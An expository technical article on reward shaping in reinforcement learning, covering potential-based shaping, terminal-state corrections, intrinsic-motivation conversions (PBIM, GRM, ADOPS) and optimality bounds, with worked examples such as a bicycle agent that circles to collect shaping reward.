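# Exact and eventual optimality under reward shaping

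## Training on one reward and being judged on another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. Reward shaping is a way to speed up that learning. The designer adds extra reward during training as a hint, typically a bonus for getting nearer to a goal or for trying something new, and afterwards judges the agent on the original reward alone.

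Designers add hints to the reward because the original reward is often sparse. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot arm that registers success only after reaching, grasping and placing in sequence. Until the arm completes the sequence by luck, every attempt scores equally badly. But the agent maximises its total reward, including the hints, and the best way to collect hints may be a poor way to do the task.

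### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An episode is one run of the task from a starting state to an end, for instance when the bicycle reaches its goal or time runs out.

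The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 on the fourth step adds about 97 to the return. Both the world and the policy may involve chance, so a policy is judged by its expected return, the average over many episodes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, so several policies can be optimal.

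Shaping changes only the reward, not the states, actions or transition probabilities. It adds a shaping term, F, to the original reward, called the task reward, R, so the agent trains on R + F. The unshaped return, G, is the discounted sum of R over an episode, and the shaped return, G′, is the discounted sum of R + F over the same episode. The agent is trained to increase G′, although its designer cares about G.

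Bahrpeyma separates the question of when a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original one from the question of when the shaped problem is easier to solve. The guarantees below answer the first question, so a shaping term can satisfy them without making the problem any easier. Bahrpeyma also uses the word "shaping" only when the task reward R stays in the sum R + F, where F is the shaping term. This excludes systems that train on a learned substitute for the task reward, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the shaping theorems all compare R + F with R.

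### The bicycle that circled

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their account of an early failure. Their first version gave the agent a reward for progress towards the goal, with no matching penalty for losing ground. The agent drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward while it headed towards the goal and receiving no penalty on the way back. This behaviour can be explained without a fault in the learning algorithm, since, as they wrote, it "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

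Klassen illustrates the failure with a short track. The bicycle can move forwards or backwards between four positions in a row. Each of these moves has a reward of −1, and a last move from the fourth position into the goal has a reward of 100. Shaping adds a bonus of 3 to each of the three forward moves along the row, which raises their reward to 2 and leaves backward moves at −1. Going forward and back again then yields +1 in shaped reward but −2 in task reward. Riding straight from the far end to the goal has an unshaped return of 97 and a shaped return of 106, while making ten loops on the way lowers the unshaped return to 77 and raises the shaped return to 116. More loops widen the difference, and without discounting, the best policy under the shaped reward is to keep looping and never reach the goal.

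Klassen leaves discounting out of this example, but the discount factor can change which behaviour is optimal under the shaped reward. Suppose the bicycle is at the fourth position. With γ = 0.99, going back and forth for ever has a shaped return of about 49, compared with 100 for finishing, so the agent should finish. With the same track and bonus but γ = 0.996, going back and forth has a shaped return of about 124, so the agent should never finish.

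*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the paper covered in Klassen's slides, traced well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that are not potential-based. Potential-based shaping assigns each state a number, its potential, and the bonus for moving from one state to the next is the next state's discounted potential minus the current state's potential.

### How far from optimal

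To compare shaping terms one needs a measure of the damage. The optimality gap of a policy π is the best achievable expected unshaped return minus the expected unshaped return of π:

gap(π) = E[G under an optimal policy] − E[G under π]

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is optimal for the task. The shaping term does not appear in the formula and matters only by influencing which policy training produces.

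The natural policy to put into the formula is the shaped optimum, a policy that maximises the shaped return. On Klassen's track with γ = 0.99, the shaped optimum rides straight to the goal and its gap is 0. With γ = 0.996, the straight ride from the far end has an unshaped return of about 96. The shaped optimum instead receives an unshaped reward of −1 per move forever, for a discounted return of −250, so its gap is about 346.

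Many shaping terms change during training. A novelty bonus, for example, shrinks as the agent sees more of its world. The shaped optimum is therefore relative to a training step t, which counts environment steps over the whole of training. It is the policy that would maximise the shaped return under the shaping at t. The shaping rule may change less often than t does. Bahrpeyma counts revisions of the rule separately and calls the stretch during which the rule is fixed an epoch.

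### Three grades of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is exact invariance, which means that every policy that is optimal under the shaped reward is also optimal under the task reward. Equivalently, at every training step t, every shaped optimum has a gap of 0. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for potential-based shaping in any environment. They also showed that any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. For example, if we assume that the environment is the track and γ = 0.99, the bonus of 3 does no harm, but this doesn't guarantee that it is harmless on another track or at another discount factor.

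Eventual approximate optimality is weaker. It requires that for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a training step H such that, for every t > H, the shaped optimum at t has a gap below ε. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) prove a guarantee of this form for shaping terms built on a potential that depends on everything observed in training so far, provided the potential is bounded and never decreases.

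The weakest case is no guarantee at all, and the main concern there is a fixed bias, meaning that for some number c > 0, the gap of the shaped optimum is at least c at every training step. Lidayan and colleagues give an example with a hundred levers, only one of which gives task reward. They added a bonus for variety in the last ten pulls, and the agent kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others. This earned it more shaped reward but less task reward than pulling the right lever every time. Longer training does not fix this, since the agent has already found the behaviour that earns the most shaped reward.

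Suppose the best achievable return in some task is 10. The three cases might then look like this at training steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000:

| | Unshaped return of the shaped optimum | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact invariance | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Eventual approximate optimality | 9, 9.9, 9.99 | 1, 0.1, 0.01 |
| Fixed bias | 9, 9, 9 | 1, 1, 1 |

The middle row requires a shaping term that changes during training. If F is a fixed function of states and actions, the shaped problem stays the same throughout training, so its optimal policies and their gaps do too. In a given task, a fixed shaping term therefore either leaves the shaped optimum exactly optimal or permanently biases it. If several shaped optima tie, this applies to the worst of them.

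Eventual approximate optimality, the middle grade, can also fail without a fixed bias. Gaps that alternate forever between 1 and 0 have no positive lower bound, but there is no step after which they all stay below a tolerance of 0.5. The middle grade requires that gaps at or above any fixed positive size eventually stop occurring.

### The best policy, the learned policy and the return along the way

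All three grades concern the shaped optimum, a mathematical object that nobody may have found. Readers can easily mistake a theorem about it for a theorem about the agent they actually have, and two other quantities make this mistake more likely.

An agent can be judged by the expected unshaped return of the policy it has learned by step t, or by the return it earns while still learning. An evaluator can estimate the first by freezing the policy, running it for many episodes and averaging the task reward. The second includes poor early episodes and exploratory actions. In a task whose best return is 10, the policy that is optimal under the shaped reward at step 100,000 might score 9.99. The learned policy might score 6 because the agent has not yet found a shortcut, and the training episodes might average 4 because one action in ten is random. These figures are consistent with each other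 and with the optimality guarantee.

Under exact invariance, the learned policy cannot do better on the task than the shaped optimum, because the shaped optimum is also optimal for the task. It can do better if the shaping term is biased. For example, a bicycle agent that has learned to ride to the goal, but has not yet discovered that circling earns more shaped reward, has a smaller optimality gap than the shaped optimum. Further training would raise its shaped return but make it fail at the task.

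Even an ideal learner, one that earns the highest expected return over its lifetime, can end with a suboptimal policy. Lidayan and colleagues' theorem on eventual approximate optimality concerns the return of a policy, but they score a learning algorithm by the expected discounted reward it collects over its whole life, including while it learns. Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed it can eat. There is a one in ten chance that a neighbouring bush holds better food, and going to look carries a penalty of 5. If the discount factor is low enough, the learner with the highest expected lifetime return stays on the weed without looking. Its final policy is therefore suboptimal in the one world in ten where the bush is better. Return during training, whether high or low, is thus weak evidence about the quality of the final policy.

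### Why there is an H but no date

In the phrase "for every ε there is an H", the tolerance ε is chosen first, and H may depend on it. For example, H might be 10,000 steps for a tolerance of 0.2 and a billion for 0.001. If a single H worked for every tolerance, the gap after H would be smaller than every positive number, so it would be zero. That would mean exact optimality from a known point on, which is a much stronger claim than the one Lidayan and colleagues prove.

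The statement also doesn't specify a rate of convergence. Gaps of 1/t and 1/log₁₀(t) both satisfy it, but the first falls below 0.01 after just over 100 training steps, while the second takes more than 10¹⁰⁰, which is more than any computer will ever run. A gap that stays at 1 for a trillion steps and then drops to 0 also satisfies the statement. The gap may even grow for a long time before H, because the condition applies only after H.

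The proof shows that a suitable H exists but gives no way to compute it. It relies on the fact that a sequence must converge if it never decreases and has an upper bound. In the lemma that Lidayan and colleagues use, H may also depend on the learning algorithm, so a value that works for one algorithm may not work for another.

A finite experiment therefore cannot refute or confirm eventual approximate optimality on its own. If the gap is still 1 after a million steps, H may come later. If the gap falls from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, as in the table, it could then stay at 0.01 forever, which would be a small fixed bias. To apply the guarantee to a particular training run, one has to know more about the shaping term, above all how much the extra reward can still favour one policy over another when training stops.

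## Exact recovery with potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping lets us calculate exactly how much the extra reward favours one policy over another. In a task that never ends, this amount is zero at every training step. The same result requires one more condition if episodes end, and a conversion if the bonus is not originally defined as a potential.

### How the potentials cancel

Write φ(s) for the potential of state s. A move from s to s′ then earns the shaping term

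F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping terms add up to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γφ(s₁) and the second contributes −γφ(s₁). The potential of s₂ cancels in the same way between the second bracket and the third. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n steps only γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀) remains. If the task goes on for ever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γⁿφ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, which leaves

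G′ = G − φ(s₀)

The starting state s₀ does not depend on the agent's policy, so neither does φ(s₀). Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same constant and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The same holds from any later state. If Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − φ(s). The value of every action in s shifts by the same amount, so the best action does not change.

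Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in 1999. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (updated in 2025) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, under the name "transformation method". The notes also derive a consequence for nearly optimal policies. Subtracting one policy's return from another's cancels the constant φ(s₀), so a policy that falls 0.3 short of the best shaped return also falls exactly 0.3 short of the best unshaped return. Preserving the set of optimal policies does not by itself guarantee this. Doubling every reward, for example, keeps the same policies optimal but turns a shortfall of 0.3 into 0.6.

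Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions would replace the harmful bonus on Klassen's bicycle track. Without discounting, shaping then adds 3 to the reward for a forward move and subtracts 3 for a backward move, so going forward and back has a total shaped reward of −2, the same as its task reward.

With discounting, a loop can still collect shaping reward. If γ = 0.9, staying in a state with potential −10 earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 10. Every other policy that starts in this state also receives a discounted total of 10 in shaping reward. Bahrpeyma warns against the common statement that a cycle generates no shaping reward. It can generate some, but no policy can raise its shaped return relative to the others by going round a cycle.

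Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using the optimal expected return from each state, V*(s), as the potential. With this choice, the best achievable shaped return is zero from every state. An optimal action has an expected immediate shaped reward of zero, and a worse action has a negative one, so the agent would only have to look one step ahead. Finding V* would already solve the task, so designers use rough guesses such as the negative distance to the goal. A bad guess may slow learning, but it cannot change which policies are optimal.

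### What the necessity clause rules out

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse for added rewards F that depend on a state, an action and the next state. If F preserves the optimal policies for all transition probabilities and task rewards, it must be potential-based, apart from harmlessly rescaling the whole reward or adding a constant to it. Any other F fails to preserve the optimal policies in at least one environment, but it may preserve them in others, as the bicycle bonus does at γ = 0.99.

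A bonus that no potential produces can change the optimal policy in one task and leave it unchanged in another. Suppose the agent can go from state X to the exit directly or through state Y. The designer gives a bonus of 3 for moving from X to Y and 0 for every other move, including staying at the exit. If a potential produced these bonuses, the exit's potential would have to be 0 because staying there earns no bonus. The potentials of X and Y would also have to be 0 because moving from either state to the exit earns no bonus. The bonus for moving from X to Y would then be 0, not 3. If the task reward is 1 for the direct route and 0 for the detour, the policy that is optimal under the shaped reward takes the detour, and its optimality gap is 1. If the task reward for the direct route is 4 instead, the direct route remains optimal, and a designer who knew this in advance could use the bonus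 without risk.

The converse also rests on an assumption about the transition dynamics. *Reward Shaping* cites Jenner and colleagues (2022) for a similar converse that assumes less. The converse covers only a bonus that the designer fixes without looking at the task reward. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward is not potential-based, but it is safe in every environment because it doubles every return.

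### When the episode ends

The derivation above let the task run for ever, but most training happens in episodes. If an episode stops after N steps, no later term arrives to cancel γᴺφ(s_N). Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derived the shaped return for this case:

G′ = G + γᴺφ(s_N) − φ(s₀)

The extra piece, γᴺφ(s_N), is the terminal term. It depends on where the episode ends, and the agent's actions influence that.

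In an example episode with one decision and γ = 0.9, exit A gives a reward of 1 and has potential 5, while exit B gives a reward of 3 and has potential 0. Without the common constant φ(s₀), the shaped return is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 for A and 3 for B. The optimal policy under shaping therefore takes exit A and has an optimality gap of 2, although F has exactly the form that the theorem requires. In Grześ's example, the exits give rewards of 0 and 100 and have potentials of 1,000 and 10, respectively. Shaping reverses the choice for every γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

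Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping term for the last move to zero, but this only shifts the problem back by one step. The sum then stops at γᴺ⁻¹φ(s_{N−1}), and the states just before the two exits can also have different potentials. Setting the *potential* of the final state to zero does fix the problem, provided the last shaping term is still applied. That term becomes −φ(s_{N−1}), which cancels the potential the agent has built up. In the example, A now scores 1 and B scores 3, each minus the same constant, so the better exit scores higher.

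The final state is whichever state a particular episode ends in. If the trainer cuts episodes off after 50 steps, the state the agent is in at that point needs a potential of zero, even though it may keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. For tasks without discounting, Ng, Harada and Russell had required shaping rewards in goal states to be zero. Grześ points out that this leaves the goal's potential unspecified, and that potential still affects the shaping reward for moving into the goal.

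With discounting, giving all exits the same nonzero potential guarantees exact recovery only if all episodes have the same length. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 10 on every exit adds 9 to the return of an agent that leaves after one step and 8.1 if it leaves after two, so it favours short episodes. In long episodes the terminal term may be too small to matter. With γ = 0.99, a potential of 5 contributes about 0.03 after 500 steps. Eck and colleagues (2016) proved invariance in the limit as the horizon goes to infinity, whereas zero terminal potentials make it exact for episodes of any length.

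### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on, for instance because the agent's estimate of how promising each state is has improved. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic potential-based reward shaping*, showed that exact invariance can survive this. If φ_t is the potential at training step t, the shaping term for a move that starts at t is

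F = γφ_{t+1}(s′) − φ_t(s)

Shaping adds φ_{t+1}(s′) when the agent enters s′ and subtracts φ_{t+1}(s′) on its next move, so the two terms cancel even though the potential changes at every step. An episode that begins at training step t has a shaped return of G − φ_t(s₀).

If the potential changes over time, the shaping reward must use the same value for a state when the agent leaves it as when the agent arrived. Suppose a state's potential rises from 2 to 5 while the agent is in it. If the program adds 2 on arrival and subtracts 5 on departure, the agent loses 3 by visiting the state, a loss that a policy avoiding the state does not incur. Learners that store old transitions and recompute their rewards later can make this error.

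The earlier boundary conditions also apply when the potential changes during training. In a continuing task, a single bound must hold for the potentials of all states at all training steps, because otherwise the potential could grow faster than discounting shrinks it. In an episodic task, the potential must be zero at the end of each episode.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-based shaping and Q-value initialization are equivalent*, showed that for learners that keep a table of estimated action values, shaping with a fixed φ has the same effect on updates as leaving the reward unchanged and adding φ(s) to the initial estimates. If the shaped and unshaped learners choose actions using only the differences between action values, they also behave identically. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this equivalence does not hold for time-varying potentials.

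The scope of the guarantee depends on why the potential changes. If it changes on a fixed schedule, adding a clock to the state makes the shaped problem an ordinary Markov decision process again. Many potentials depend instead on what the agent has done, as in one of Lidayan and colleagues' examples, the number of distinct states the agent has visited so far in training. Making the shaped problem Markov then requires adding the whole history h to the state. A "policy" now assigns an action to each combination of state and history, which makes it a learning algorithm, and its return covers the agent's whole lifetime. Over that lifetime the shaping terms telescope as before, and Lidayan and colleagues prove that the best learning algorithm under the shaped reward is also best under the task reward.

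Bahrpeyma stresses that invariance over such an enlarged state does not imply invariance in the original task. For example, suppose a two-step episode has γ = 0.9, and the potential is the number of distinct states the agent has visited so far, which is 10 at the start. A familiar route to the exit has an unshaped return of 1. Another route of the same length has an unshaped return of 0.5 and passes through a state the agent has never seen. The discounted terminal potential is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 for the familiar route and 0.81 × 11 = 8.91 for the other. The shaped returns are therefore 9.1 and 9.41, before subtracting the starting potential, which is the same for both. The best policy for this episode under the shaped reward takes the second route, even though its unshaped return is 0.5 lower.

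Over the learner's lifetime, the potential at the end of one episode is the potential at the start of the next, so the two cancel and do not distort the comparison between learning algorithms. But an evaluator who freezes a policy and measures its return per episode wants to know how well it performs on the original task. Even without shaping, the best learner may settle for a suboptimal policy, like the caterpillar that stays on its weed.

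### Converting arbitrary bonuses

Most exploration bonuses are not differences of potentials. Intrinsic motivation methods reward agents for reaching rarely visited states, or for observations that a prediction network gets wrong. A group at North Carolina State University has developed three ways to convert such a bonus so that it preserves the original task's optimal policies.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced the first, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its bonus F_i as usual on every step i except the last. On the last step it receives a deduction that cancels everything it has collected, scaled up to undo the discounting:

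F′ on the last step = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

The discounted total of the shaping rewards is zero for every episode, so the shaped return equals the unshaped return whatever the agent does. The same reasoning works in the middle of an episode. Any bonus the agent earns from then on will be cancelled later, so the remaining shaping rewards add up to the deduction for bonuses it has already earned, which the next action can't change.

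This argument needs one assumption, that a bonus does not depend on actions the agent takes after receiving it. Forbes and colleagues call such bonuses "future-agnostic". Novelty and prediction-error bonuses meet this condition. The main counterexample they give is empowerment, a bonus for states from which the agent's later actions strongly influence what happens.

PBIM is potential-based, although the designer never writes down a potential. If U_i is the discounted sum of all bonuses from step i to the end of the episode, then PBIM's shaping term is F_i = U_i − γU_{i+1}, which has potential −U_i. The designer doesn't need to know U_i, because only the difference F_i enters the reward. Forbes and colleagues show that shaping preserves the optimal policies if the action at step i cannot change the expected value of γᴺ⁻ⁱφ_N − φ_i, where φ_i is the potential at step i. Grześ meets this boundary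 condition by setting φ_N to zero. In PBIM both terms depend on the agent's actions, but their dependence on the current action cancels.

As a side effect, if all bonuses are positive, early states look good to the learner and late ones look very bad, because the whole deduction comes at the end. This is often the opposite of what exploration needs. Forbes and colleagues therefore also define a normalised version, which first subtracts a running average from each bonus so that the final deduction is about zero on average.

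The deduction need not wait until the end. In generalized reward matching (GRM), which Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, developed from PBIM, the designer chooses a matching function m. For each bonus, earned at step j, the number m(i, j) is the share to deduct at step i. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and no deduction may come before its bonus. The reward at step i becomes

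F′_i = F_i − Σ_j γ^{j−i} F_j m(i, j), summed over all steps j up to and including i

Deducting each bonus in the step that earned it leaves no bonus at all, and deducting everything on the last step gives PBIM. In between, the designer can choose a fixed delay. For a four-step episode with γ = 0.9 and a raw bonus of 1 on every step, the payments are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Discounted total |
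|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw bonus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| PBIM | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3.72 | 0 |
| GRM, delay of one step | 1 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −1.11 | 0 |

With the short delay a steady bonus nearly disappears after the first step, and what mainly gets through is a change in the bonus.

GRM makes the same assumption about future actions as PBIM. Forbes and colleagues also claim that GRM is equivalent to potential-based shaping, meaning that every potential-based term that satisfies their boundary condition is a GRM term and vice versa. This is slightly too strong, because a GRM bonus adds up to zero over every episode, whereas the shaping terms from an ordinary potential with zero terminal value add up to −φ(s₀), so the two can match only up to a constant. Their proof also requires that no bonus be deducted in full in the step that earned it, which is impossible for a bonus earned in the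 last step. The constant doesn't affect the optimal policies, since no action can change it.

Late deductions become a problem in long episodes. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated that the scaling factor reaches about 10¹⁹ with γ = 0.99 and 4,500 steps. They blame deductions of this size for PBIM's failure to learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Their alternative, ADOPS, changes the bonus only where the bonus would otherwise alter the choice of action, rather than trying to cancel it.

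For each action, ADOPS compares the shaped return after that action with the shaped return of an optimal action. Write V and Q for the best task return from the state and the task return after the action, and V_I(s) for the highest bonus return from s that a policy optimal for the task can collect. The action's shortfall in shaped return is

c = V + V_I(s) − Q − F − γV_I(s′)

If the action is worse than optimal on the task, the correction added to F is the smaller of 0 and c − ε, where ε is a tiny positive number. This lowers the bonus just enough to leave the action behind by ε. If the action is optimal on the task, the correction is the larger of 0 and c, which raises the bonus until the action ties with the other optimal ones.

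In the two-exit example, suppose a plain bonus of 5 for taking exit A replaces the potentials. The task reward is 1 for A and 3 for B, so c = 3 − 1 − 5 = −3. ADOPS reduces the bonus to just under 2, which brings A's total reward to just under 3. ADOPS would leave a bonus of 1.5 unchanged, because A's total would then be only 2.5. PBIM would remove the bonus in both cases.

ADOPS can therefore keep bonuses whose total depends on the agent's actions, while GRM and PBIM cannot. Forbes and colleagues prove this difference with a bonus equal to the task reward. Adding this bonus does not change which policies are optimal, but GRM would have to make its total the same for every policy, removing the information in it. ADOPS also works in tasks without episodes and with bonuses that depend on future actions.

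The rule above uses the optimal task return, which the agent is still trying to learn. The practical version instead uses the learner's estimates for its current policy. The proof for this version assumes that these estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would give a clearly preferable one. The result therefore applies to the policy to which training converges, not to the shaped optimum at every training step.

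ADOPS also doesn't preserve differences in return, as potential-based shaping does. After the correction, exit A is worse than exit B by only ε in shaped return, but by 2 in task return. Forbes and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷ in their experiments, so an agent within a millionth of the best shaped return could still be taking exit A.

### The dispute over cancelling at the episode's end

PBIM takes the bonus back at the end of the episode, which makes its guarantee exact: the optimal policies of the original task are unchanged in every episode, even if a novelty bonus depends on the entire training history. Forbes and colleagues count the late deduction as an advantage. A learner takes a long time to connect a penalty at the end with a bonus hundreds of steps earlier, so the bonus still guides the learner in the meantime. They concede that this can fail in easy environments, where the learner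 may learn that the bonus is worthless before it solves the task.

The case against making each episode's bonuses sum to zero, as PBIM does, starts from the value of information. Lidayan and colleagues define this as the increase in the return that an ideal learner can expect from its present state, thanks to what it has observed since training began. Exploring a part of a maze that turns out to be empty has positive value, because the learner can then concentrate on the rest. It is reasonable to take back a bonus for nearness to the goal when the episode ends, because the agent goes back to the start, but the agent keeps its knowledge of the maze. Under PBIM, the total bonus is zero both for the first episode that explores a dead end and for the twentieth, although only the first taught the agent something it can use later.

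Both arguments are sound, but one concerns a frozen policy and the other a learner. A frozen policy doesn't carry what it discovers into the next episode, so a discovery has no value for its return after the episode ends, and rewarding it creates a bias like the gap of 0.5 in the two-route example. A learner does use its discoveries, but it can't work out which episodes were worth having from a signal that sums to zero in every episode. A designer who wants to keep rewarding discoveries has to accept a terminal term that favours some policies over others. How much this harms the final policy depends on whether that advantage shrinks as the agent runs out of things to discover.

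## Approximate optimality after a finite training step

A potential that records discoveries favours the policy that discovers the most. If the potential never decreases and has an upper bound, this advantage must eventually disappear. Lidayan and colleagues turned this idea into Theorem 4.3 of *BAMDP Shaping*, which establishes eventual approximate optimality, the middle of the three grades of guarantee.

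### The theorem

Write h_t for the history at training step t, meaning every state, action and reward observed since training began. A history potential φ assigns a number φ(h_t) to each history, and the shaping term for the move that ends at step t is

F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

Lidayan and colleagues call such a term a BAMPF, short for BAMDP potential-based shaping function. A BAMDP, or Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, is a model whose state includes everything the learner has observed.

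The theorem places two conditions on φ. It must be bounded, and it must never decrease as training goes on. The number of distinct states visited so far meets both conditions in a finite world, since it cannot fall and cannot exceed the number of states. The conclusion is that for every ε > 0 there is a training step H such that, for every t > H,

E[G under π′_t] > E[G under π*] − ε

Here π′_t is the shaped optimum at step t, and π* is an optimal policy for the task.

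### What remains at the end of an episode

Suppose that every episode lasts N steps and that one of them begins at training step t. The intermediate potentials cancel, which leaves

G′ = G − φ(h_t) + γᴺφ(h_{t+N})

The starting potential φ(h_t) is fixed when the episode begins, so it is the same for every policy. The final potential φ(h_{t+N}) depends on what happens during the episode, so the terminal term can favour one policy over another. Forbes and colleagues prevent this in their exact constructions by requiring that the agent's current action cannot change the expected value of the terminal term. Lidayan and colleagues allow the action to change it and show that the effect fades.

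In the earlier example with two routes to an exit, the shaped optimum took the unfamiliar route because discovering a new state raised the potential from 10 to 11, which outweighed the loss of 0.5 in task return. After that discovery, the potential is 11 whichever route the agent takes next time, so the familiar route becomes the shaped optimum, with an optimality gap of 0.

### Bounding the gap

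The same reasoning gives a bound for any task with episodes of equal length. Since π′_t has the highest shaped return, its shaped return is at least that of π*. Both policies have the same φ(h_t), which drops out of the comparison:

E[G under π′_t] + γᴺE[φ(h_{t+N}) under π′_t] ≥ E[G under π*] + γᴺE[φ(h_{t+N}) under π*]

Moving the terms around puts the optimality gap on the left:

gap(π′_t) ≤ γᴺ(E[φ(h_{t+N}) under π′_t] − E[φ(h_{t+N}) under π*])

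Because φ never decreases, the final potential under π* is at least φ(h_t). Replacing it with φ(h_t) can only make the right-hand side larger, so

gap(π′_t) ≤ γᴺ(E[φ(h_{t+N}) under π′_t] − φ(h_t))

The shaped optimum therefore gives up no more task return than the discounted rise in potential that it expects to cause. That rise cannot take φ above its ceiling, sup φ, which gives a simpler bound:

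gap(π′_t) ≤ γᴺ(sup φ − φ(h_t))

An evaluator can compute this number from the potential's ceiling and its current value, without knowing the optimal policy. Lidayan and colleagues don't write the bound in this form. Their proof replaces the expected rise with ε and then drops the factor γᴺ, because it is at most 1. The theorem therefore holds even without discounting, but the factor is worth keeping because it can be very small. With γ = 0.99 it falls as follows:

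| Episode length N | γᴺ | Bound on the gap if φ can still rise by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.605 | 6.05 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 |

For long discounted episodes the guarantee thus comes close to exact invariance from the first training step, before the agent has discovered anything.

The bound is less reassuring if the task reward also comes late. Suppose the only task reward is 1 on the last of 1,000 steps. Discounting shrinks that reward nearly as much as it shrinks the terminal term, so a policy that never earns it has a gap of only about 0.00004. A rise in φ of slightly more than 1.01 on the same step would be worth more than the whole task. Long episodes therefore protect early rewards much more than late ones. The bound also applies only to discounted return. Lidayan and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99 in their experiments on Mountain Car, a standard test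 task, but reported undiscounted returns, which the small factor γᴺ does not protect.

### A limit on the total over training

The bound on a single episode leads to a bound on the whole of training, which Lidayan and colleagues do not state. Suppose the learner plays the current shaped optimum in every episode. Each episode's expected gap is then at most γᴺ times the expected rise in φ during that episode. The potential at the end of one episode is the potential at the start of the next, so these rises add up to the total rise since training began. It follows that

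sum of the expected gaps over all episodes ≤ γᴺ(sup φ − φ(h₀))

For example, suppose φ starts at 0 and has a ceiling of 10, with γ = 0.99 and episodes of 200 steps. The expected gaps then add up to at most 1.34, however long training lasts. Each episode with a gap of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.1 to the total, so the expected number of such episodes is at most about 13. For gaps of 0.01 or more, the limit is about 134 episodes.

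A finite total rules out an expected gap that declines as slowly as 1/k in the k-th episode, because such gaps shrink to zero but add up to infinity. Long delays are still possible. The shaped optimum may take a billion steps to reach the last undiscovered state, and the bound allows one of the 13 bad episodes to come after that. The conditions of the theorem therefore limit the expected number of bad episodes but don't determine H.

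### Convergence in one run and on average

The finite total also fills a gap in the published proof. Lidayan and colleagues start from the fact that a bounded sequence that never decreases must converge, so in any one training run there is a step after which φ never again rises by ε or more. They conclude that the *expected* rise under the shaped optimum is also below ε. But convergence limits only the rises that occur in that run, while the expected rise is an average over everything that could happen in the next episode.

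In a given run, φ can converge even though its expected rise per episode never falls below the tolerance. Suppose φ starts at 0, and in each episode the shaped optimum has a one in ten chance of making a discovery that permanently raises φ to 1. In a run that never makes the discovery, φ stays at 0 and so has converged from the start, but its expected rise is 0.1 in every episode, which is above a tolerance of 0.05.

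Such endless bad luck has probability zero, and summing over episodes shows that the same is true in general. The expected rises are never negative, and the average of their total over all possible runs is at most sup φ − φ(h₀). Because this average is finite, the total is finite with probability one, and its terms must then shrink to zero. So if the learner plays the shaped optimum in every episode, then with probability one there is an H after which the gap stays below ε.

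This H varies from run to run. In the example, about 12% of runs have not made the discovery after 20 episodes, and about 3 in 100,000 have not made it after 100. No fixed number of episodes is enough for every run. However, a single H exists for the weaker claim that the gap averaged over runs stays below ε, because the averaged gaps also have a finite sum.

### When the potential has no ceiling

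Lidayan and colleagues describe an "infinite TV", a screen with endlessly many channels, each showing something new but useless. Suppose φ counts the distinct things the agent has seen, episodes last 50 steps and γ = 0.99. Watching for a whole episode raises φ by 50, which adds about 30 to the shaped return. Walking to the goal past familiar states has an unshaped return of 10 and leaves φ unchanged. The optimal policy under shaping therefore watches the TV in every episode, and its gap stays at 10 because the agent never runs out of new things to see, as it would in a finite world.

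A ceiling on φ is sufficient but not necessary. If φ can rise by at most 1/k in the k-th episode whatever the agent does, it may grow without limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. But the gap in the k-th episode is at most γᴺ/k, which shrinks to zero. How close the final policy is to optimal depends on how much φ can still rise within one episode.

### When the potential goes up and down

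A bounded potential that fluctuates can cause a permanent bias. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of Curiosity, an intrinsic reward proportional to the error of a model that predicts the next state. If the prediction error itself is used as a history potential, a television that flips between channels at random keeps the potential high while the agent watches, and the potential drops when the agent looks away.

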